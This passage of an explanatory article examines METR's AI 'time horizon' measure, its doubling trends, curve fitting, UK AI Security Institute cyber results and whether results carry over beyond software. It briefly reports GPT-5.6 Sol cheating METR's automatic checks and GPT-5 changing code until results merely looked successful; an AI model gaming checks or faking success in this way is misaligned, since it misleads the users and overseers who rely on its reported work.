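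Here too, the two ends of the four-to-seven-month range describe different periods, though the range can look like a margin of error around one estimate. The panel's graph, which it adapted from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows a doubling every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

The panel's forecast of "days" proved right within five months, at a 50% success rate. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026. If the time horizon doubled every four to seven months, it would reach a 40-hour week between September 2026 and February 2027. In November METR reported up to 27 hours on its new tasks, or more than three working days.

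The panel's summary presents the doubling time without mentioning that METR's tasks were nearly saturated, even though the panel warns elsewhere that many AI tests are saturated.

UN News, the UN's own news service, gives the loosest official version. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, writes that, according to researchers, the complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete "has been doubling every few months". The article attributes one study's finding to "researchers" and omits both the restriction to software and the fact that METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Le Poidevin, writing for Reuters, kept the figure of four to seven months but also described "task complexity" as doubling and did not mention software in that sentence.

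The caption of the panel's graph describes METR's measure as one of complexity, and Bengio and colleagues use the word in their introduction to AI agents, so the journalists did not invent it. Longer tasks are often more complex, but METR measures only length. A task twice as long takes twice as many hours, but nobody has defined what would make a task twice as complex.

Both groups of experts also seem to have confused the time spent on a task with the task's length when describing RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The United Nations panel writes that agents outperform researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeed less often on tasks of eight hours, and Bengio and colleagues write nearly the same thing. But RE-Bench has only eight-hour tasks. METR compared the scores of people and agents after different amounts of time on the same problems, and the agents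 led after two hours but not after eight. This shows that agents made faster early progress, not that they could do short research projects and failed at long ones.

The agreement between the two reports adds little support for the trend, because both take it from METR and some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Stronger support would have to come from separate tests.

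### The UK's own measurements

The UK AI Security Institute applied METR's method to its own cybersecurity tasks for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. The length of task that models could complete at a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute calls this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster. METR's original estimate was seven months, with a confidence interval that extends just past eight, so the two results are compatible.

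The caption of the institute's graph gives the success rate, explains where the task lengths come from and credits METR. The executive summary first says, less precisely, that performance in some areas "is doubling every eight months", when only task length was doubling. The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025, and a success rate cannot keep doubling for long. The summary gives the correct version a few lines later.

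In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published more detailed results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Each task asks a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. The institute had by then timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and still relied on estimates for the rest. It used an 80% success rate and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes.

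The institute also explained how to read a result. It estimated that, with that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks are similar to those in the test. This is the most careful official statement of a time horizon among these documents because it gives the success rate, the field, the human time and the test conditions.

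In February 2026 the institute had estimated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. This trend starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Leaving out any single model changes the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. The institute also calculated a doubling time from METR's results for a similar period:

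| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Mostly software | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, late 2025 | Cybersecurity | 50% | 2023 to 2025 | 8 months at most |
| UK AI Security Institute, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's data, as analysed by the institute in May 2026 | Mostly software | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |

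Faster progress may not fully explain the fall from eight months to 4.7. The later estimate leaves out the slower years before late 2024, and the institute had timed people on some of the tasks before making it. The change in success rate probably doesn't explain the fall, because the institute's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%.

The UK and METR figures for the period since late 2024 are close, which is good evidence that the fast pace is not limited to METR's tasks. It is much weaker evidence about AI outside computing. Cybersecurity overlaps heavily with programming, METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and the two organisations test many of the same models.

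The UK tests hit the same ceiling as METR's. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once the institute removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit therefore makes comparisons possible, but the resulting time horizons understate what the models can do.

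The institute's harder test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that the AI has to attack in many steps. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These networks were small and undefended, and the AI started with access to them.

The institute's advice is the clearest case here of an official recommendation that draws on a time-horizon trend. The institute argues that now is the time to invest in strong basic security, and refers readers to guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre. It does not tie this advice to a date, and its staff write that the evidence cannot show when AI will reach a given level of ability or how it would perform against defended systems in the real world. The advice would be sensible whether the doubling time were five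 months or eight, because it depends only on a rough idea of the pace.

### AI 2027 and the US Vice President

The chart also reached politicians less directly through AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario that used METR's trend in forecasting when AI would automate its own development. In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too.

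This is much weaker evidence of the chart's influence than a citation. METR's trend is one input to the scenario's dates, and a reader can take the story seriously without having an opinion on the trend. In his answer, Vance talked about competition with China and did not link either the scenario or the chart to a US government decision.

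## Human hours, machine hours and the 50% success rate

The hours in a five-hour time horizon are the working time of skilled people, so the figure does not mean that an AI agent works alone for five hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the agent's own working time is not used in the calculation. An agent that solves each task in a minute has the same time horizon as one that takes all night, provided they succeed on the same tasks and stay within METR's limits on time and tokens.

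### How long agents take

When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR, largely because they take fewer steps. A programmer usually writes some code, runs it, corrects it and looks things up, while an agent can often write the whole program in one go. Many agents also write code faster than people do. An agent four times as fast as a person would take 75 minutes to finish a task that takes the person five hours.

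David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, described how agents work through the tasks in a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. On the longer tasks, he said, an agent takes roughly 10 to 50 actions and reasons at length before each one. METR let it use around 8 million tokens, which the host, Daniel Filan, compared to the text of six Bibles. Even so, Rein thought a run cost at most about a tenth of what a qualified person would charge. He expected very long tasks to become expensive for AI too.

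The run times AI companies advertise can differ greatly from METR's figures. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had worked on software continuously for 30 hours. METR put the same model's 50% time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes. Both numbers appear in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion in which one commenter asked what the 30 hours could mean if the model could not manage even two hours of human work, and pointed out that anyone can make a model run for 30 hours by slowing it down.

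The commenter is right that running time is a poor measure of ability, since a faster computer would shorten it without making the model worse. But the two figures don't contradict each other. As the commenter accepted, Anthropic had not claimed that the run was worth 30 hours of a person's time. METR's figure is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50% across a fixed set of tasks. The length of a run doesn't show how often the model succeeds, and an agent can fill 30 hours with many small jobs or repeated attempts at the same one.

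At least some of the trade press has made this correction. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) states that a 50% time horizon does not measure continuous running time.

### Why short tasks do not add up to a long one

In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. Serial labour is work that has to be done in order because each step depends on earlier ones. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, or a search through ten million words of text, as one long task, because many people could share the work.

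The distinction matters because errors do far more damage in serial work. Suppose an agent solves each one-hour problem half the time. On 1,000 separate problems, it will get about 500 right, and each right answer is useful by itself. If each problem depends on the answer to the one before, an uncorrected mistake spoils all the work after it. The agent would solve the first ten problems correctly less than once in 1,000 attempts.

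Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses the same reasoning to explain why an agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks succeeds less often on two-day tasks. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right. To succeed half the time over two days, it would need a success rate of about 71% on each.

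This is also why a company can keep an agent busy for weeks even if the agent's time horizon is only an hour. Fixing 1,000 small, unrelated faults in a program is a lot of work, but each fix is a short task in METR's sense.

### Whose hours they are

Most of the professionals METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they were new to the task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the existing code, so someone who already knows the project would probably need less time.

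If a regular member of the team would need only 30 minutes for one of METR's two-hour tasks, an agent with a two-hour horizon can replace 30 minutes of that person's work, with a 50% success rate. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired.

The choice of people affects the time horizons much more than it affects the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If all the times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon could then be anything from 52 minutes to about four and a half hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

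Filan raised a different problem with human time, which doesn't reflect how many people can do a task. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about the same. METR's method would give both tasks the same length, even though far fewer people can solve the equation.

Rein replied that this was deliberate. Other benchmarks already test expertise with questions few people can answer, and METR wanted to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore have far more knowledge than the person METR timed and still fail partway through a job that the person would finish.

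### What "half the time" means for a single task

METR says that an agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length falls somewhere between always completing the same half of them and completing each one on half of its attempts. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest.

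Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If success depended only on the task's length and on luck, this would happen in about 60% of cases. So tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, and its success depends more on the particular task than the 50% figure suggests.

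Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every attempt were a coin toss, when three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. For GPT-5's three groups of tasks, assuming a 50% success rate on those it sometimes completes, the figure is 62.5%. More attempts would raise it towards two thirds but not beyond. The real limit may be somewhat higher, because METR makes only about six to eight attempts at each task and the agent might eventually complete some of those it has always failed. Retrying is also useful only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

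This is less of a problem for someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day, because they can find out from a few trials whether the agent does it reliably. The 50% figure is more relevant to someone who has a new task and knows only how long it would take a person.

### From 50% to 80%

GPT-5's 80% time horizon is about 25 minutes, so reducing its failures from one in two to one in five means giving it tasks less than a fifth as long. A reply to tdko gives 95% confidence intervals of one to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and eight to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had found that earlier models' 80% horizons were also roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons.

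These two horizons determine the logistic curve for GPT-5. At an 80% success rate, the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so the slope b is 1.39 divided by 2.45, or about 0.57.

The same slope gives a 99% horizon. The odds are now 99 to one, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. Dividing this by 0.57 gives 8.1, so the task must be 8.1 halvings shorter than 137 minutes, which is about 30 seconds. If the curve is right, a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds or less.

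### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler relationship. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time, however much of the task it has already done. Success then declines in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

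p(t) = 0.5^(t / h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long as the 50% horizon. The table applies both curves to GPT-5. METR measured the time horizons in the first row and the 25-minute figure, and the other figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
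|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

Ord's 44 minutes is well inside METR's confidence interval for the 80% horizon, so this comparison alone cannot show which curve fits better. The curves also differ for tasks longer than the 50% horizon. On an eight-hour task, GPT-5 would succeed about 26% of the time under the logistic curve but only 9% under a constant failure rate.

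Ord argued that his curve fitted METR's original data about as well as the logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He also used his curve to suggest a possible reason why agents fail at long tasks. A long task may consist of many steps that all have to go right, and agents may not be good at recovering from a mistake. He asked for a formal comparison of the two curves.

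People's success rates declined more slowly than this model predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, that would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their own mistakes. Ord also suggested that the decline is slower because the data combine people of different abilities. The weaker ones fail early, so those still working after several hours are mostly the stronger ones, who are less likely to fail.

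The same thing can happen with tasks. If some tasks of a given length are easy for an agent and others are nearly impossible, the agent fails the hard ones early. An agent that is still on course after an hour is probably working on an easy task, so its risk of failure drops. GPT-5's three groups of tasks suggest this happens.

After a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably does fall during a task. If so, agents do better than his half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The logistic curve for GPT-5 differs from the half-life model in the same way. The half-life model therefore probably overestimates how long a task an agent can do reliably.

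### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The figures of 30 seconds and two minutes are extrapolations rather than measurements, and they differ by a factor of four. Both come from extending a curve into a range where METR's data are not enough to determine which curve is right.

The logistic curve is especially unreliable at success rates as high as 99% because it predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, while real agents occasionally fail them. METR (2026) tested how much this matters by recalculating the horizons as if Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better, because the curve could now drop more steeply. A few failures on short tasks can therefore almost halve the 80% horizon, and they would have an even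 larger effect at 99%.

Kwa estimates that a real measurement would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. In early 2026, METR's whole suite had roughly 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. A model with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of the 300. With only 30 tasks, it would most likely fail none, and a model with a true rate of 97% would also have a good chance of a perfect score. The tasks have to be varied because a narrow set could miss the kind of task that the agent fails in real use.

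Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost all the tasks to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions or scoring, no model could score more than 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Faults matter less at 50%, where one participant in the LessWrong discussion notes that GPT-5's horizon might have been 161 minutes instead of 137 without spurious failures, an increase of less than a fifth. METR also says that tasks short enough for a 99% horizon are hard to design and hard to time people on.

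METR nevertheless expects the 99% horizon to be growing at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of success rate did not create the trend, but it is weaker than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve and they are therefore not independent. Kwa writes that an improvement on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, and calls that horizon "kind of an afterthought".

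The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has also grown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 and about ten for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons were about 12 hours and a little over one hour. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the best 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fivefold. Part of this difference may come from the enlarged task suite and from the odd failures on easy tasks. Without those failures, Opus 4.6's ratio would be around four, so it is unclear whether reliability is really falling behind.

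### Is 50% the wrong number to publish?

METR chose 50% because it is the easiest success rate to estimate. An agent succeeds at many tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and fails at many longer ones, so the data constrain the estimate from both sides. When METR fitted other reasonable curves to recent models' results, the 50% horizon fell by up to 35%, while the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%.

Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest another reason for caution about the 80% horizon. They found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI barely changes between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Success rates are therefore nearly flat across that range, and a small change in a model's success rates can move its 80% horizon a long way. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in this range.

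People also fail at tasks, so some critics think METR makes AI look worse than it is. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. By this measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and models reach human level in about 2026 or 2027.

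The question is fair, since an employer choosing between a person and an AI doesn't need either to be perfect. But METR's human data don't answer it well, because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to ability. They would probably do better in a job where failure had consequences. The proposed measure will also grow very fast as the two success curves approach each other, because a slight improvement in the model then moves their crossing point a long way.

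### When delegating a task makes sense

A 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to an AI. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The person writes the instructions, checks the results, notices every failure and redoes the failed tasks from scratch. Redoing them takes an average of one hour per delegated task, so delegating saves time only if the instructions and checking take less than an hour per task.

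If they take 15 minutes, the person spends an average of an hour and a quarter instead of two hours, which is worthwhile even though the agent fails half the time. If they take 75 minutes, the person would be quicker on average working alone.

A task with a higher success rate is not always better to delegate. GPT-5 completes 25-minute tasks about 80% of the time, which saves the person 20 minutes on average, but writing the instructions and checking the result can easily take that long. A longer task with a lower success rate may be more worth delegating if the result is quick to check.

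The result changes if the person cannot tell that the agent has failed. Suppose an unnoticed mistake in a 25-minute task later takes 20 hours to repair. At an 80% success rate, the expected repair time is four hours per task. The agent would have to succeed about 98% of the time to break even. Kwa also writes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, when reliability is critical and the result is hard to check.

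The 50% horizon may understate what AI agents can do on tasks that are easy to check, because an agent that can run the check itself can see its failures and keep correcting them. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this claim about software engineering tasks whose results are both easy and cheap to verify.

But the agent must not be able to cheat the check. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found behaviour that it classified as cheating. eWeek reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Someone who relied only on the automatic score would have accepted work that a careful reviewer would reject.

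How an agent fails also matters. A programmer in the LessWrong discussion described giving models a coding task based on a wrong assumption. GPT-5 would work for a long time, changing the code until the result looked like success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would generally stop and ask for clarification. The programmer preferred Sonnet's behaviour but thought it probably scored worse on METR's tests. This is one person's experience, but a user can answer a question in a minute and can lose days to a mistake that looks like success.

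Kwa points out that even if a longer horizon means an agent needs help half as often, each failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to resolve. To estimate how much faster an AI makes someone, researchers would need to know how long that person spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work by hand. Kwa suggests getting this data from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools.

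## Whether the trend holds outside software

METR's time horizons apply to software tasks, but many people read a one-hour horizon as covering anything a person can do in an hour.

### How software tasks became all tasks

In spring 2025, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised people on social media who were extending the chart's line. One prediction was that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on "most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks". The deadline passed in spring 2026. That November, models failed to design useful evaluations, which counts against the prediction, although designing evaluations is only one kind of messy work.

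According to Witkin, many posts went further and implied, or simply stated, that AI might soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Epoch AI, 2025) tests the broad reading of the chart against email. Most emails take less than an hour to write, so an AI that could do most one-hour tasks should have taken over email. The essay uses real emails to explain why this had not happened. An AI would have to know whether the recipient wanted a job and when they were free to answer an email about it, or what two people had said to follow up on their conversation. Remote work of all kinds makes up only about 35% of tasks in the US economy by some measures, and software makes up a smaller share.

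Epoch AI concluded that METR's paper does not show that AI can do most one-hour tasks, and doubted that METR's researchers believed it did. METR has since said on its website that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours.

### METR's measurements in other fields

In July 2025 METR published a follow-up study by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* lists the study's fields as computer use, mathematics contests, scientific questions, questions about videos, self-driving and simulated robotics. METR used existing benchmarks, such as OSWorld for computer use and GPQA for science, and worked out how long the tasks take people from whatever data it could find.

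These times were rougher than those for METR's own tasks. For one mathematics contest, METR divided the average time people took by the share who got the answer right, so a 10-minute question that half of them solved counted as 20 minutes. For questions about videos, its early results used the video's length, although a person can often find the answer faster by skipping through it.

In a January 2026 summary of the results, Kwa wrote that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at perceiving what was on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of mid-2025 completed a little over 40%. By then, the best models could complete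 half of METR's software tasks that take people an hour or more. The OSWorld scores for AI are now out of date, and Epoch AI expected them to exceed 85% by the end of 2025.

Kwa also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The same model's horizon on METR's software tasks was 1 hour 53 minutes, more than 50 times longer. Kwa does not explain how he got the two minutes, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.

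METR's method can handle a short horizon in another field, but it requires AI to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Otherwise there is no meaningful length at which success drops to 50%. On the video questions, METR found only a low correlation between how long a question takes people and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR itself doubted the "soundness" of the time horizon for these questions.

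OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark made from real freelance software jobs. Kwa had expected price to be a decent substitute for the hours an engineer would need, and writes that he still doesn't know why it failed to predict success. Clients may pay more for urgent jobs or rare skills, which would make price a poor guide to hours. But the result is awkward for METR because its method should work best on software jobs.

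METR's method gave plausible results for some other fields, but for videos the human times did not predict success well enough. The progress report's statement that METR "validated" the method by applying it to other fields is therefore too strong.

### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere

Marcus and Davis thought the chart's vertical axis made little sense even for the tasks METR used. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. They suspected that someone could build two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right, so its horizon could be either figure. They also asked where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for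 about five years.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, makes a more general version of this objection. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but nobody would say Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult because they need a lot of calculation, a new scientific idea or the ability to persuade someone, and there is no obvious way to convert all of these into hours.

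Epoch AI gives the example of chess, where a similar analysis would have given computers time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and would give them horizons of decades today. The calculation depends on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time. Still, it is a useful warning against applying a time horizon from one field to another, because the chess computers of the early 1990s could not do a day's office work.

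These arguments show that no single time horizon can describe AI in general, as METR itself accepts, but not that human time is a bad measure within software. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well across METR's suite as a whole, despite the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

Marcus and Davis go too far when they say nobody can make meaningful predictions from the graph. Another set of tasks might have given GPT-4 a different horizon, but METR can still measure how fast models improve on a fixed set. A commenter on the LessWrong essay defended the trend this way, comparing it to scaling laws. These are regular relationships between the size of a model's training and its prediction errors, and researchers rely on them without a full theory of why they hold.

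### Different levels, similar slopes

METR's main reply is that other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels. If every field improved at the same rate, a lower level would just mean a delay. A field with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than software's is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, so if horizons double every four to seven months, it would reach software's present level in roughly two to four years.

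But the rate varies by field. In METR's early results, the horizon for mathematics contests grew about 50-fold in one year, doubling about every two months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew sixfold in three years, doubling about every 14 months. A field whose horizon grew at Tesla's rate would fall further behind software every year.

A constant delay is also a poor assumption if one weakness causes the gap. Models that misread the screen will fail at most computer tasks, however short. Once developers fix the problem, the horizon could jump much more than the trend predicts.

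Critics also doubt how much the similar trends prove, because the benchmarks share flaws. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* points out that benchmarks mostly consist of precisely specified problems whose answers a computer can check. AI companies can train models on such problems, so models tend to be unusually good at them. This applies to contest mathematics and science questions as much as to METR's software tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's similar trend in cybersecurity has the same limitation.

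One commenter on the essay estimated that METR's follow-up might be roughly two-to-one evidence that the time-horizon approach works across fields, which would raise a probability of one in two to two in three. The commenter thought it provided almost no evidence about how good AI currently is at the abilities that matter most, such as inventing new science.

Gregory Lewis offers a different explanation for the similar curves in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty:

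human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − human ability)

If each step up in difficulty makes a task take people ten times as long, and AI improves by a steady one step a year, its time horizon would grow exponentially, from one minute to ten to 100. This would happen in any field where human times rise with difficulty in this way, so similar exponential curves could reflect how people work rather than how AI improves.

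There is some evidence for this. Lewis cites research on mental tests, where completion times tend to differ by ratios. He also notes that the share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen in roughly straight lines, with each extra six percentage points corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian gave each model an ability score that is not expressed in hours. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly.

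Lewis's argument is a good reason not to say that AI is becoming exponentially more capable. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, this update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. But the chart can still be useful for forecasting. If the trend in hours continues, AI will reach month-long software tasks on the same date whether or not its underlying ability is growing exponentially.

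### A test on thousands of office tasks

The broadest evidence from 2026 comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They chose tasks that involve text and on which an AI might save at least 10% of the time. People with experience of the work estimated how long each task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or more, which meant that a manager would accept them without edits.

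Success depended only weakly on length. When a task took people ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60% to about 53%. On METR's data, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope four times as steep, which would take the success rate from 60% to about 34%. The relationship also varied between types of job. The last column of the table is calculated from the slopes in the study:

| Type of job | Average success | Fall from a 60% success rate if a task takes ten times as long |
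|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 10 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 7 points |
| Management | 56.0% | 7 points |
| Business and financial | 55.6% | 4 points |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | No clear fall |
| Legal | 49.8% | No clear fall |

When the curve is this flat, a time horizon can be very misleading. The curve for all 41 models together reaches 50% at about 100 hours, far beyond METR's software horizons for models of that period. But even the best models' 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. The 50% horizon makes the models look ready for weeks of office work, while the 80% horizon makes them look almost useless.

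Doubling times also depend on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's original trend. But on their curve, doubling the length lowers success by only about two percentage points, so a small improvement in the answers produces a large increase in the horizon. When success required an answer better than an average worker's, the doubling time was only 1.6 months, even though the failure rate was falling more slowly.

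Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the scores are out of date.

The study is limited because the models wrote a single answer of at most 700 words and did not open files or use other software. The prompt also contained all the necessary information, which a worker might have spent hours or days collecting. This could have made long tasks much easier for the AI and flattened the curve. Errors in the workers' time estimates could also have flattened it, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's results.

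The curve for computer and mathematical jobs was nearly as flat as the average, so the distinction between software and other work probably doesn't fully explain the difference from METR's results. The form of the tasks also seems to matter, since METR's agents have to carry out many dependent steps, while these models only had to write one good answer.

Mertens and colleagues compare the two patterns to waves and tides. If METR's pattern held across the economy, AI would take over short tasks first, then move fairly quickly from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at each group of longer tasks, like a wave. In their data, success rose by similar amounts on short and long tasks, more like a tide. For this kind of text-based office work, the time a task takes a person is therefore a weak predictor of when AI will be able to do it. Nguyen and Fithian think human time may not be the best scale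 for robotics either.

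## Whether test results carry over to real software and research work

METR's software tasks are tidier than most of what programmers and AI researchers do. Since 2025 METR has tried several ways of measuring how much this matters, and in November 2026 OpenAI published figures for tasks its researchers had given to agents. Almost all of this evidence suggests agents do worse on real work than on tests. It is much harder to tell whether they are also improving more slowly on real work.

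### Messier tasks

METR calls a task messy if it has features of real work that tests usually leave out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists 16 of these features, including limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. METR counted how many of them each task had, for all the tasks that take people at least a minute. The average was about three, and no task had more than eight. METR thought writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

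Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length. When METR split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, success rose at similar rates on both from older models to newer ones, with no sign of levelling off on the messier half.

This is good evidence about moderately messy tasks but little evidence about very messy ones, because the suite had none. METR accepts that progress may be meaningfully slower on the work an AI would have to do to replace software engineers. METR's staff read the records of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

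Witkin argues that if messier tasks are closer to real work, then METR's most important result, and the better headline, is that no model passed 30% on the messier half of its tasks. He bases this on five differences between METR's tasks and real ones, all of which METR lists itself. Code scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work. Agents never have to cooperate or compete. Few tasks limit the agent's resources, few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them.

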